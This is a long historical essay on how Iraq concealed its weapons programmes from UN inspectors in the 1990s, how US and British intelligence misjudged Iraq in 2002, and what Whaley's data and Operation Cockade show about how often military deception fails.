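An Iraqi report from Al Atheer, where scientists had worked on the design of a nuclear weapon, shows how the committee's orders reached one site. The staff had to move documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, remove signs of their real work, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections. An inspector who compared the declaration, the buildings, the papers and the witnesses would then find that all four channels agreed, because the same people had decided what each contained.

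Two weeks before the first biological inspection, workers at the Salman Pak laboratory tore down several buildings that had survived the war. They crushed a steel chamber for testing aerosols and left it at a dump several kilometres away. They also bulldozed the laboratory site, covered it with fresh soil, and burned documents that Iraqi officials said the bombing had destroyed. Iraq moved 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Officials coached the people inspectors wanted to interview. Government escorts filmed the interviews, which made workers less willing to talk.

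Iraq was also good at finding out what the inspectors knew. Its agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and got spies into UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. The inspectors' questions also revealed how much they knew, and Iraq tended to admit only that much. Tucker observes that its declarations gradually came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Agreement between the two was poor evidence that either was complete, because Iraq had fitted its declarations to the assessments. UNSCOM and the IAEA eventually stopped telling the Iraqis everything they had found.

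Several organisations shared the concealment work. The Military Industrialization Corporation, which ran the weapons factories, supplied the technical knowledge. The Mukhabarat, the general intelligence service, had experience of buying equipment abroad through front companies. The Special Republican Guard provided trucks and guards. UNSCOM concluded that the Special Security Organization directed the effort, though it worked most of this out only after 1995.

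### Destroying the weapons along with the evidence

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had kept back, although the resolution required inspectors to be present. It admitted this only in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. Iraq later said it had kept no records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction.

The destruction was real, but Iraq also used it to deceive. Its officials scattered unrelated parts among the remains of warheads so that inspectors would think they had counted every warhead, and melted down other weapons so that nobody could count them. Iraq said it had destroyed 89 missiles but had destroyed only 83. According to UNSCOM's report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), the other six seem to have been a cover for undeclared tests and for Iraq's attempts to build its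 own missiles. Iraq had to account for each of the 819 missiles it had bought from the Soviet Union, so it presumably listed as destroyed the missiles it had used in secret tests.

In 1992 UNSCOM examined the remains and found them partly consistent with what Iraq had declared. A pit full of real missile parts is persuasive evidence, especially when much of the account that goes with it is true. The method also harmed Iraq later, because Iraq had no records to show when it insisted that the weapons were gone.

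### 1991: the trucks and the car park

The denial of the enrichment programme lasted less than three months. In June 1991 a human source gave an IAEA team information that identified large saucer-shaped objects in American photographs as calutrons. The Iraqis moved the calutrons' magnets by truck from Tuwaitha to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors saw them on the way, but guards kept the team out of the barracks until the trucks had left. With the help of American satellites, UNSCOM's headquarters in New York traced the trucks to a military depot at Fallujah and told the team. On 28 June the inspectors arrived as the trucks were driving out, chased them and took photographs while soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq issued a revised nuclear declaration on 7 July.

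Iraq controlled neither the human source nor the satellites, but it might still have hidden its enrichment work if inspectors had had only one of them. Analysts had already looked at pictures of the magnets without recognising them, and the source's story alone would have been one man's word. By following up the tip, the inspectors got photographs that Iraq could not explain. Even so, FAS quotes the IAEA's complaint that Iraq kept denying what Al Atheer was for and where it had developed its gas centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium.

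In September another IAEA team searched a Baghdad office building and found papers and microfilm about the design of a nuclear weapon. Soldiers held the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents. Government papers were normally a channel that Iraq controlled, but the inspectors reached these files before anyone had sorted them.

Surprise visits after 1992 mostly found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi spies, who warned sites that a team was coming. There was probably also less to find, because Iraq had destroyed so many weapons in the pits in 1991.

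### 1995: 39 tonnes of food for bacteria

Until the summer of 1995, Iraq maintained that its military biology work had consisted of ten people doing basic research. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that in 1988 an Iraqi agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospitals and ordered too much by mistake.

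In a report that the United Nations published in April 1995, UNSCOM rebutted Iraq's explanation that the growth media was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Hospitals normally buy growth media in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils quickly after opening, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They did not include the types that hospitals used most, but were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Meanwhile, the health ministry had kept buying its usual small quantities.

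The inspectors could find only 22 tonnes. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the material and its paperwork after the war. No deliveries had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and Iraq had not sent replacements to the looted hospitals, although it still had plenty in store. Iraq produced documents to prove the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

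Iraq controlled the officials, the delivery notes and the story about the riots, but not the foreign suppliers' records. Clerks in Baghdad could easily forge a delivery note, but changing the suppliers' records would have required help from firms in other countries, and the sales were already seven years old. Iraq had lied to suppliers at the time of the sales, for instance by giving a false destination for a fermenter (a vessel for growing bacteria in bulk), but it had not hidden how much it was buying.

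It was hard to think of an innocent use for 39 tonnes of growth media, but people who visited the production plant could draw opposite conclusions about it. Iraq said that the plant, a secretive desert complex called Al Hakam, made animal feed. UNSCOM's biological monitors went there more than 20 times between April and October 1995. Tucker says that many inspectors thought the plant could not have made biological weapons because it lacked the safety measures that Western workers would have needed. In fact, Iraq had accepted the danger. Other details did look suspicious, such as a dryer that made particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to reach deep into the lungs.

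On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents as part of an offensive programme, but denied having put them into weapons. The suppliers' records could not show whether that denial was true, since they covered only what Iraq had bought. The records may not fully explain the timing of the admission either, because Iraq wanted the oil embargo lifted and had offered to discuss biology if UNSCOM reported enough progress on everything else. UNSCOM had just told the Security Council that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete, a judgement it soon had to withdraw.

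### Hussein Kamel and the chicken house

On 7 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq had threatened to stop cooperating on 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week of Kamel's departure, it dropped the threat and invited the inspectors back. Its ministers claimed that Kamel had hidden information from them as well. On 17 August Iraq told Ekéus that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, as Ekéus was leaving for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping at a farm, which he said had belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there contained more than half a million pages of documents.

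Ekéus did not question Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq had made its biggest admissions before the inspectors heard anything from him. Iraq could not know what he would say, and it had more to gain by confessing first than by waiting for him to expose it.

Unlike Kamel, the chicken-house documents were a channel Iraq controlled, because it chose which papers to hand over. FAS reports that aerial photographs showed nothing stored at the farm before Kamel left, and containers arriving the day after. The farm's manager told UNSCOM that officers of the Special Security Organization had taken it over about ten days before the handover. The boxes contained nothing from the defence ministry, whose records were intact, according to Iraqi officials.

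The documents were still genuine and very damaging. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that its work on VX, a nerve agent, had ended in 1988 without going beyond the laboratory. The papers showed that the work had run from 1985 until the end of 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale. Iraq lied about the documents' provenance by claiming that Kamel had hidden them on his own. The British had also used true information to protect a lie when they let Garbo send accurate reports, but Iraq gave up far more of it, and the lie it was protecting was much smaller.

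### What did Kamel tell the inspectors?

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records about three hours of conversation in Amman between Kamel, Ekéus, Ekéus's colleague Nikita Smidovich and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA. Tucker repeats a story from *Der Spiegel* that Kamel refused to speak in front of the UN's interpreter, whom he recognised as a spy he had planted. The note mentions only an interpreter from the Jordanian court, who may have been a replacement.

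When Smidovich asked about the biological weapons, Kamel replied that "nothing remained". He said there was "not a single missile left" and that he had personally ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. He later said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

Kamel said that Iraq had kept blueprints, computer disks and moulds for making missiles, and that the Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers, one of them in pieces. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel said it was "the first step to return to production".

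Zifferero also showed Kamel a document about the nuclear programme that the inspectors had received by fax in April. Kamel said it was a forgery, full of mistakes, and possibly the work of Egyptian intelligence. Zifferero had already concluded that it was a fake. Iraq did not control this channel, but somebody else had apparently used it to make Iraq look guiltier than it was, so inspectors could not assume that a source was free of deception just because Iraq did not control it.

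There were good reasons to doubt Kamel. He had run the programmes that Iraq was hiding, and he took credit for the destruction and the decision to disclose. He first said Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then said it had done so before. He also said Iraq had ended its VX programme after the war with Iran, but the chicken-house papers contradicted this. Ekéus later told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel's claim about the stockpiles, and pointed out that some growth media were still missing.

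But Kamel was now Saddam's enemy, and a story about hidden weapons would have suited him better. An Iraqi record of a meeting two months earlier, the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba’ath Party Members to Discuss the Results of* (1995), shows Saddam telling party members that Iraq has no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The inspectors did not have that record. Kamel's statement about the destruction remained secret until *Newsweek* obtained the note in 2003, according to Democracy Now!. Searches after the invasion that year found no stockpiles.

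### What access added

German inspectors in Kent would have exposed FUSAG, the largely notional army group that threatened the Pas de Calais in 1944, within a week. Iraq did have inspectors on its territory, and to keep deceiving them it had to demolish laboratories, keep machinery moving for years and blow up most of its hidden missiles. In that sense the inspections disarmed Iraq even while it was deceiving the inspectors, and Kamel told Ekéus not to underestimate how effective the inspections had been.

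Yet UNSCOM admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, despite hundreds of visits. It had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and its monitors mostly went to sites that Iraq had declared. Access to any building was of limited use when inspectors did not know which one to enter. Most of the leads came from satellites, a human source, suppliers and a defector, and the inspectors could then follow them up.

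Sampling gave the inspectors evidence that did not depend on what Iraqis told them. In 1998 laboratories tested fragments of warheads that Iraq had blown up in 1991 and found breakdown products of nerve agents, VX in particular. Iraq had said that these warheads had never held any chemical agent. The fragments showed that Iraq had lied about what some destroyed warheads had contained, but not that it still had any VX.

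The inspectors could also confront the people who were deceiving them, which Foreign Armies East could never do with the Soviet General Staff. For six years Iraq said it had destroyed its hidden launchers in July 1991. When UNSCOM checked old aerial photographs and found the claim was false, Iraq changed the date to October. Tucker credits much of UNSCOM's progress to interviews in which inspectors repeatedly returned to such inconsistencies. Iraq had to keep answering because the oil embargo remained in place and the Security Council sometimes threatened force.

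### The hunt for the concealment system

Because of the chicken-house papers, UNSCOM reasonably suspected that an organisation that had hidden half a million pages for four years might still be hiding something. From 1996 it therefore investigated the concealment system itself, which took its inspectors to the bases of the Special Republican Guard. The Washington Institute points out that this force also protected the regime. Iraqi guards blocked the inspectors at the gates in March and June 1996. During the June standoffs, the U-2 photographed vehicles moving at nearby security sites.

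The investigation uncovered much about Iraq's past concealment and found evidence of more recent violations. A major in the Special Republican Guard had hidden missile-making equipment at a private villa until March 1992. Iraq said that ten vehicles had taken missile parts to a remote site in July 1991, but photographs showed more than a hundred vehicles there. In 1995 inspectors discovered that the Mukhabarat was helping Iraq import guidance parts for long-range missiles. In July 1998 a team at air force headquarters found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector.

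The inspectors did not find a hidden stockpile. In March 1997 a team searched 17 sites with possible links to the concealment system and found nothing that the UN resolution banned. On other visits, inspectors found emptied rooms, missing files and wiped computers. In a 1998 briefing reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment*, UNSCOM nevertheless told the Security Council that it had evidence of a "systematic, centrally controlled mechanism" for concealment. According to an article the Washington Institute published that year, UNSCOM had detailed information about three nuclear weapons that were complete except for their cores, down to the names of the officers hiding them and the type of truck they used. Inspectors never got to check this information.

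Iraq did obstruct the inspectors, but this was weak evidence that it had weapons. Suppose a convoy would leave a security base as inspectors approached 90% of the time if Iraq was hiding missiles there, and 60% of the time if it only wanted to protect the president's secrets from foreigners. Each convoy would then favor hidden missiles by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent convoys would give a combined ratio of about 58, but the same motive would explain all ten, so the tenth adds very little evidence to the first. UNSCOM conceded that Iraq's resistance at these sites was "in some ways understandable".

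Al-Saadi, an adviser to the presidency, gave Iraq's official reply in a paper titled *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*. He blamed Kamel and other individuals for hiding the documents, and said the government had handed everything over once it learned of them. UNSCOM had strong evidence that individuals were not solely to blame, since Special Republican Guard officers had looked after the documents for years. Even if the government lied about who hid the documents, it could still have been telling the truth about having no weapons.

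In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the UN resolution put the duty of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled access to the most basic information. Even if Iraq had wanted to meet that duty, it could not easily have done so, because it had destroyed so many weapons without keeping records. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998.

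The following March a panel of 20 experts, several of them from UNSCOM and the IAEA, reviewed the results in a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels established* (1999). Inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 imported missiles and at least 73 of the 75 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq had declared. They had supervised or confirmed the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA had seen no indication that Iraq possessed nuclear weapons. But Iraq had not accounted for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and nobody could say how much biological agent it had made.

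The panel concluded that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes. It mentioned a possible "point of impasse" because recent investigations had been yielding less and less. It accepted that no search of a whole country could prove that nothing remained, and said that how much uncertainty to tolerate was "a policy judgement".

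## Can expecting deception mislead as badly as missing it?

In October 2002, almost four years after UN inspectors left Iraq, the American intelligence agencies reported that the country had biological weapons, was producing chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They set out these judgements in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological stocks soon after the 1991 war, had not resumed production and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme.

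The agencies were right that Iraq was developing missiles that broke the UN's range limit. The Survey Group also found some old chemical munitions, and it believed that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. American forces recovered almost 5,000 more munitions between 2004 and 2011, all left over from the 1980s. But the estimate had described up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it made in the previous year, and no stockpile like that existed.

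The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons, blamed thin collection and careless analysis in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). It also found that analysts who had once underestimated Iraq had come to treat signs that the country had no weapons as signs that it was hiding them.

### The lesson of the 1990s

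In November 1990 the agencies thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. Discoveries in 1991 and 1995 showed that they had badly underestimated its nuclear and biological programmes. After that, it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was still hiding something. The commission blamed analysts for no longer testing that suspicion, not for starting from it. In twelve years they wrote no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as an exercise in contrary thinking.

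In *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 review of its own work that the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and released, the CIA concluded that Iraq had meanwhile become more truthful. In passages quoted by Time, the reviewers wrote that Iraq had decided it could not sustain widespread deception under sanctions and had begun to disclose more. But its record of "cheat and retreat" made its new statements hard to believe. The reviewers observed that once analysts know someone is an effective deceiver, that knowledge weighs heavily in their later conclusions.

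*Iraqi Denial and Deception Far Beyond Battlefield Tactics* (Rhem, 2002) describes an October 2002 Pentagon briefing at which a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst showed journalists a satellite photograph of some plain buildings in a residential neighbourhood, which he called a suspected biological weapons facility. He said the issue was how many other such facilities remained undetected. He also argued that Iraq's denials could not be true because it had not accounted for many of its chemical delivery systems. Most of his examples of Iraqi deception came from the 1990s or earlier, and several were genuine. They were good evidence that Iraq knew how to hide weapons, but poor evidence that it still had any. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had made a related mistake by assuming Iraq's production would keep growing regardless of inspections.

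### What an empty site can show

Iraq was supposedly making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The analysts seem never to have considered that the inspectors had found nothing because the laboratories didn't exist.

As with the missing reports before Bagration, the value of an empty site as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something if it was there. If Iraq had hidden its laboratories perfectly, a search would find nothing whether or not they existed, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and an empty site should leave the odds unchanged. If each search had a 10% chance of finding an existing laboratory, the ratio would be 0.9, and an empty site would count slightly against the laboratories' existence. It could never count in favour, because a search is certain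 to find nothing when nothing is there.

The CIA's sentence is tempting because it is partly true. Fruitless searches make it more likely that any laboratories are well hidden, but they also make it less likely that there are any. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the laboratories exist. He thinks Iraq is equally likely to have hidden them perfectly or to have hidden them badly enough that each search has a 10% chance of finding them. After 20 fruitless searches, the probability of perfectly hidden laboratories should rise from 40% to 62%. The probability that there are none should also rise, from 20% to 31%, because badly hidden laboratories would probably have been found by then.

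This analyst should still be 69% sure that the laboratories exist, and no number of further searches could take him below 67%. Searches can't count as evidence against laboratories that he believes no search could find. Only a different kind of evidence could change his mind, such as a reason to doubt the people who told him about the laboratories.

### Curveball and his apparent witnesses

The main informant was an Iraqi code-named Curveball, who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence he had worked on mobile plants for making biological agents. The Germans passed his story to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of these reports, the American agencies went from saying Iraq could have biological weapons to saying it had them.

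The Germans did not let the Americans question Curveball. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, describes how his words were translated from English and Arabic into German and then back into English. According to a 2004 report by the Senate intelligence committee, the only American official to meet him before the war was not sure he "was who he said he was". The DIA unit that distributed his reports did not try to check him. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and thought that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible, an attitude the committee called a "serious lapse". The analysts did find Curveball credible, because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed, but a well-informed liar could have produced reports with all these qualities.

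One piece of evidence did contradict him. He had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site, but satellite photographs showed a wall across their path. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. That was possible, but they needed to compare how likely it was with how likely he was to get the layout wrong if he was inventing his story. If Iraq would have built such a decoy at one genuine site in twenty, and a man inventing his story would have got the layout wrong half the time, then an invented story was ten times as likely as a true one to conflict with the photographs in this way.

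The estimate cited several sources for its claim about the mobile laboratories, and on 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness's account. The table lists those sources.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made it all up |
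| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | A foreign service would not say who he was |

The DIA had warned its readers about the third man but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts who did not remember the warning began using the report again in July 2002. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings on Powell's speech but did not realise that some of the material came from this man.

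Four independent sources, each right 80% of the time, would have a combined likelihood ratio of 256. Without the known fabricator, the ratio drops to 64, and the agencies had no good reason to think any of the other three was that reliable.

In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed more support for Curveball. Some of the buildings he described existed, inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had supposedly reproduced his design and found that it worked. A CIA officer who distrusted him had already objected that the buildings proved only that he had been there. The test probably never happened. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working model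 would have shown only that Iraq could have built such a plant.

CIA officers still disagree about who knew of the doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, said that a German official warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he passed the warning on. The director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied receiving it. Tenet later wrote that the German official remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even this milder version contradicted what Powell told the Security Council.

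The CIA's investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed Curveball. They thought he had lied to get asylum. He was therefore more like Ostro, the freelancer in Lisbon, than Garbo.

### How a few sources came to look like many

The agencies produced much of the agreement about Iraq themselves, so it could arise without a single deceiver. Readers of CIA reports often could not tell whether a series of them came from one informant or several. The president's daily briefing returned to the same subjects so often that, in the commission's view, repetition could look like confirmation.

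Circular reporting also happened between countries. Several services received Curveball's reports, and at a meeting in 2001 all the participants judged the core of his story reliable, but they were all relying on the same man. The commission thought that services had often shared reports without identifying the sources, and that this helped explain why Western governments were nearly unanimous.

Curveball helped to confirm the physical evidence for his own story. In the spring of 2003, coalition forces captured two trailers in Iraq. He looked at photographs and picked out components like those he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as probable biological weapons plants, but the Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

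Before the war, several informants said that Iraq had no banned weapons. Intelligence officers dismissed these reports as disinformation or did not follow them up, much as Hitler had dismissed the correct forecast of the Normandy landings. One informant said that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because in the Middle East that would be suicide. The commission thought he might have come closer to the truth than anyone else. If a service keeps the informants who report weapons and discards those who deny them, the ones it keeps will agree with one another even if they are all wrong.

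British intelligence relied partly on different informants and made similar mistakes. Lord Butler, a retired civil servant, led the official inquiry. Its report, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. In one case, an established agent had passed on reports about chemical and biological weapons from a new contact with links to the Iraqi opposition. The agent's good record on other subjects did not show whether the contact was telling the truth. After the war, the British withdrew several important claims, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents, according to the Acronym Institute.

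### Aluminium tubes and tanker trucks

The agencies also fitted technical evidence to what they expected. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and without the tubes the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which the CIA called a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so its statement alone was weak evidence. But the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

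The U.S. Army's specialists advised that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, but had not found out how precise the tubes in Iraqi or comparable American rockets had to be. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, did not believe the tubes were for enrichment. The Survey Group later agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets. The commission said the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

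The claim about chemical weapons came mainly from satellite photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used this type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002, analysts saw many more of them and concluded that Iraq was distributing chemical weapons to its army and must therefore have recently made more. But American satellites also began photographing suspect sites more often that month, including depots with no regular earlier pictures for comparison. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had increased. The trucks may have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire.

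Each step in this argument depended on the one before it, but the analysts did not carry their doubts from one step to the next. Someone who is 70% sure of each of three steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only 34% sure of the conclusion. Curveball's reports made the error worse. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme, but they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

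### Why did Saddam obstruct the inspectors?

The analysts' best argument was Iraq's own behaviour, since a government with nothing to hide had an obvious interest in letting inspectors see that. The Survey Group favoured one explanation, known as "deterrence by doubt", that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have the weapons. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's mass infantry attacks in the 1980s and helped deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his keeping the inspectors out. Many of his generals thought he had hidden weapons, and were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that there were none.

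The rival explanation, that Saddam was protecting the forces that kept him alive and in power, better fits the timing and location of the confrontations. The standoffs began in 1996, when UNSCOM started inspecting those forces' bases. During the June 1996 standoffs, Iraq's security services were breaking up a CIA-backed coup plot. Iraq also knew by early 1998, from spying on the inspectors, that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included the buildings of Saddam's security forces. The next month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq.

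The theory of deterrence by doubt also has to account for Iraq's constant public denials, and for a private meeting in 1995 at which Saddam told party members that Iraq had no such weapons. Its defenders can reply that he needed the denials to get sanctions lifted and used obstruction to create doubt. But a theory that explains both denial and obstruction is hard to test. Saddam's fear for his security better explains the standoffs of 1996 to 1998, though fear of Iran may help explain why he kept the inspectors out for the next four years.

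Saddam may also not have understood how guilty he looked. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed that the Americans already knew he had no weapons, he would have seen less need to prove it.

### The cost of each mistake

An analyst who becomes more suspicious of an adversary will catch more lies but also reject more true statements. With the same evidence, the agencies could have reduced the chance of repeating 1990 only by increasing the chance of a false alarm. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing real weapons would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the chance that the weapons exist is above 10%.

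In 2002 analysts leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon have to face the weapons. This made sense for a commander deciding whether to issue protective suits, since unnecessary suits do little harm. A government deciding whether to invade needed a much higher probability that the weapons existed, because a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary war. The same estimate informed both decisions, and the analysts did not tell readers which way they had leaned. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. But it accepted that the expectation of war had made them more willing to believe dubious reports, so politics could influence their judgements without direct orders.

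Evidence can make both mistakes less likely if it would look different depending on who is telling the truth. In early October 2002, American agencies received documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, but they did not examine them properly for months. When the IAEA got copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Curveball had claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 people at a biological weapons plant. Travel records that the CIA obtained in January 2004, ten months after the invasion, showed that he had not been in Iraq at the time.

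## How often does deception through several channels fail, and what exposes it?

Most famous deceptions succeeded. A deception that changed nothing gives historians little to write about, and a target who sees through one may keep quiet to exploit it. Heuer thought intelligence analysts had a similar problem, because people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Finding out how often deception fails would require collecting cases without favouring the memorable ones.

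*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) began the best-known count of how often deception works, examining 168 military operations between 1914 and 1968. By 1980 the collection covered 232 engagements up to 1973, and a CIA research programme analysed it. Attackers achieved surprise in about 93% of cases when they used deception and in about a third when they did not. Surprise followed in 106 of 110 cases when the false story fitted what the victim already believed, and still followed in 17 of 21 when it did not.

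On these figures, deception failed about one time in sixteen. The failure rate was 4% for stories that fitted the victim's beliefs and 19% for those that did not, which supports Magruder's principle. Each group had only four failures, but if fit made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. A bigger worry is that whoever judged the fit presumably knew how each case had ended.

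### How Whaley found his cases

Whaley used a convenience sample, meaning the cases he happened to find in the books he read. His main list contained only operations that involved surprise, deception or both. For comparison, he added 53 battles that he knew had involved neither.

Whaley's figure for how often attackers achieved surprise without deception is almost meaningless, because it depends on how many battles he added for comparison. One of his 1969 tables lists 73 operations without deception, and the attacker achieved surprise in 20 of them, or 27%. The other 53 are the battles he added. If he had added 530, the rate would have been below 4%.

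The 93% has a different weakness, because Whaley searched less hard for deceptions that had surprised nobody. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalled that only six of his cases had come to his attention already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule that whenever a source reported surprise, he would look closely for even faint hints of deception, which was a sensible way to find hidden cases. He also finished just before the British and American governments began to open their wartime deception files, so many failures were probably still secret.

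A random sample avoids some of these problems. *Military Deception in Focus*, a study in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, examined 40 randomly chosen historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of them, whereas earlier estimates had been above 80%. These figures measure how often commanders use deception and don't directly measure how often it fails, but the gap between them suggests how much the choice of cases can affect the results.

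### Did more kinds of deception work better?

Whaley recorded the types of ruse each deceiver used, such as feints, dummy installations, planted rumours, false radio traffic and press leaks, but not the number of channels. Several types can reach the target through one channel, since one reconnaissance aircraft might photograph both a feint and a field of dummy tanks. One type can also use several channels, as when different agents spread the same rumour. Whaley admitted that in very many cases he knew only some of the ruses, and that he had certainly missed many uses of radio in the Second World War.

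His scale for the "intensity" of deception, which apparently counts these types, is still the closest measure in the data to a count of channels. He scored surprise from 0 to 5, with a point for each thing the victim misjudged: whether an attack was coming, its time, place, strength and style.

| Intensity of deception | Operations | No surprise | Surprise on four or five points |
|---|---|---|---|
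| 0 | 73 | 53 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | 78 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 to 8 | 16 | 1 | 9 |

More elaborate deceptions were associated with more complete surprise. The victim was wrong on four or five points in 56% of them, compared with 12% of the simpler ones. But about 6% of each group achieved no surprise. The difference in completeness may partly reflect the records, because a historian with a full archive will find more ruses and more of the victim's mistakes.

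These figures therefore cannot give a failure rate for deception through several channels. They also concern surprise, which is only one of the things a deceiver may want. Cockade, the Allied deception of 1943, was meant to make the Germans fight an air battle and keep troops in the west, and it has no entry in Whaley's 1969 list.

### Operation Cockade

The British ran Cockade with much the same organisation and channels they used for Fortitude a year later. According to Bacon, the Allies passed the false story through double agents, decoy signals, false troop concentrations, and extra bombing and reconnaissance flights. Cockade had three parts, all due in September.

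| Operation | False target | Supposed force | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starkey | Boulogne | British and Canadian troops | Needed a convincing air and naval attack |
| Tindall | Stavanger, in Norway | Five real divisions in Scotland | Beyond the range of air support, and short of gliders |
| Wadham | Brest | 13 divisions, some sailing directly from America | Beyond the range of air support |

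Starkey was the most important. Its planners wanted the Americans to fly 2,300 heavy bomber sorties, or individual flights, against the Boulogne area in 14 days. General Ira Eaker, who commanded the American bombers in Britain, objected that his bombers had flown only 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months. The plan required more than seven times that rate and would have interrupted his bombing of Germany. He got the commitment reduced to 300 sorties, though he promised more from units still in training. The planners also wanted two battleships to sail with the fake invasion fleet as bait for German aircraft, but the Royal Navy would not risk them.

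In the end 30 ships sailed towards Boulogne, and neither the German navy nor the air force came out to meet them. The Germans did not send more reconnaissance aircraft either. They also moved ten divisions out of northern France, the opposite of what Cockade was meant to achieve. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of British Bomber Command, called the plan "at best a piece of harmless play acting".

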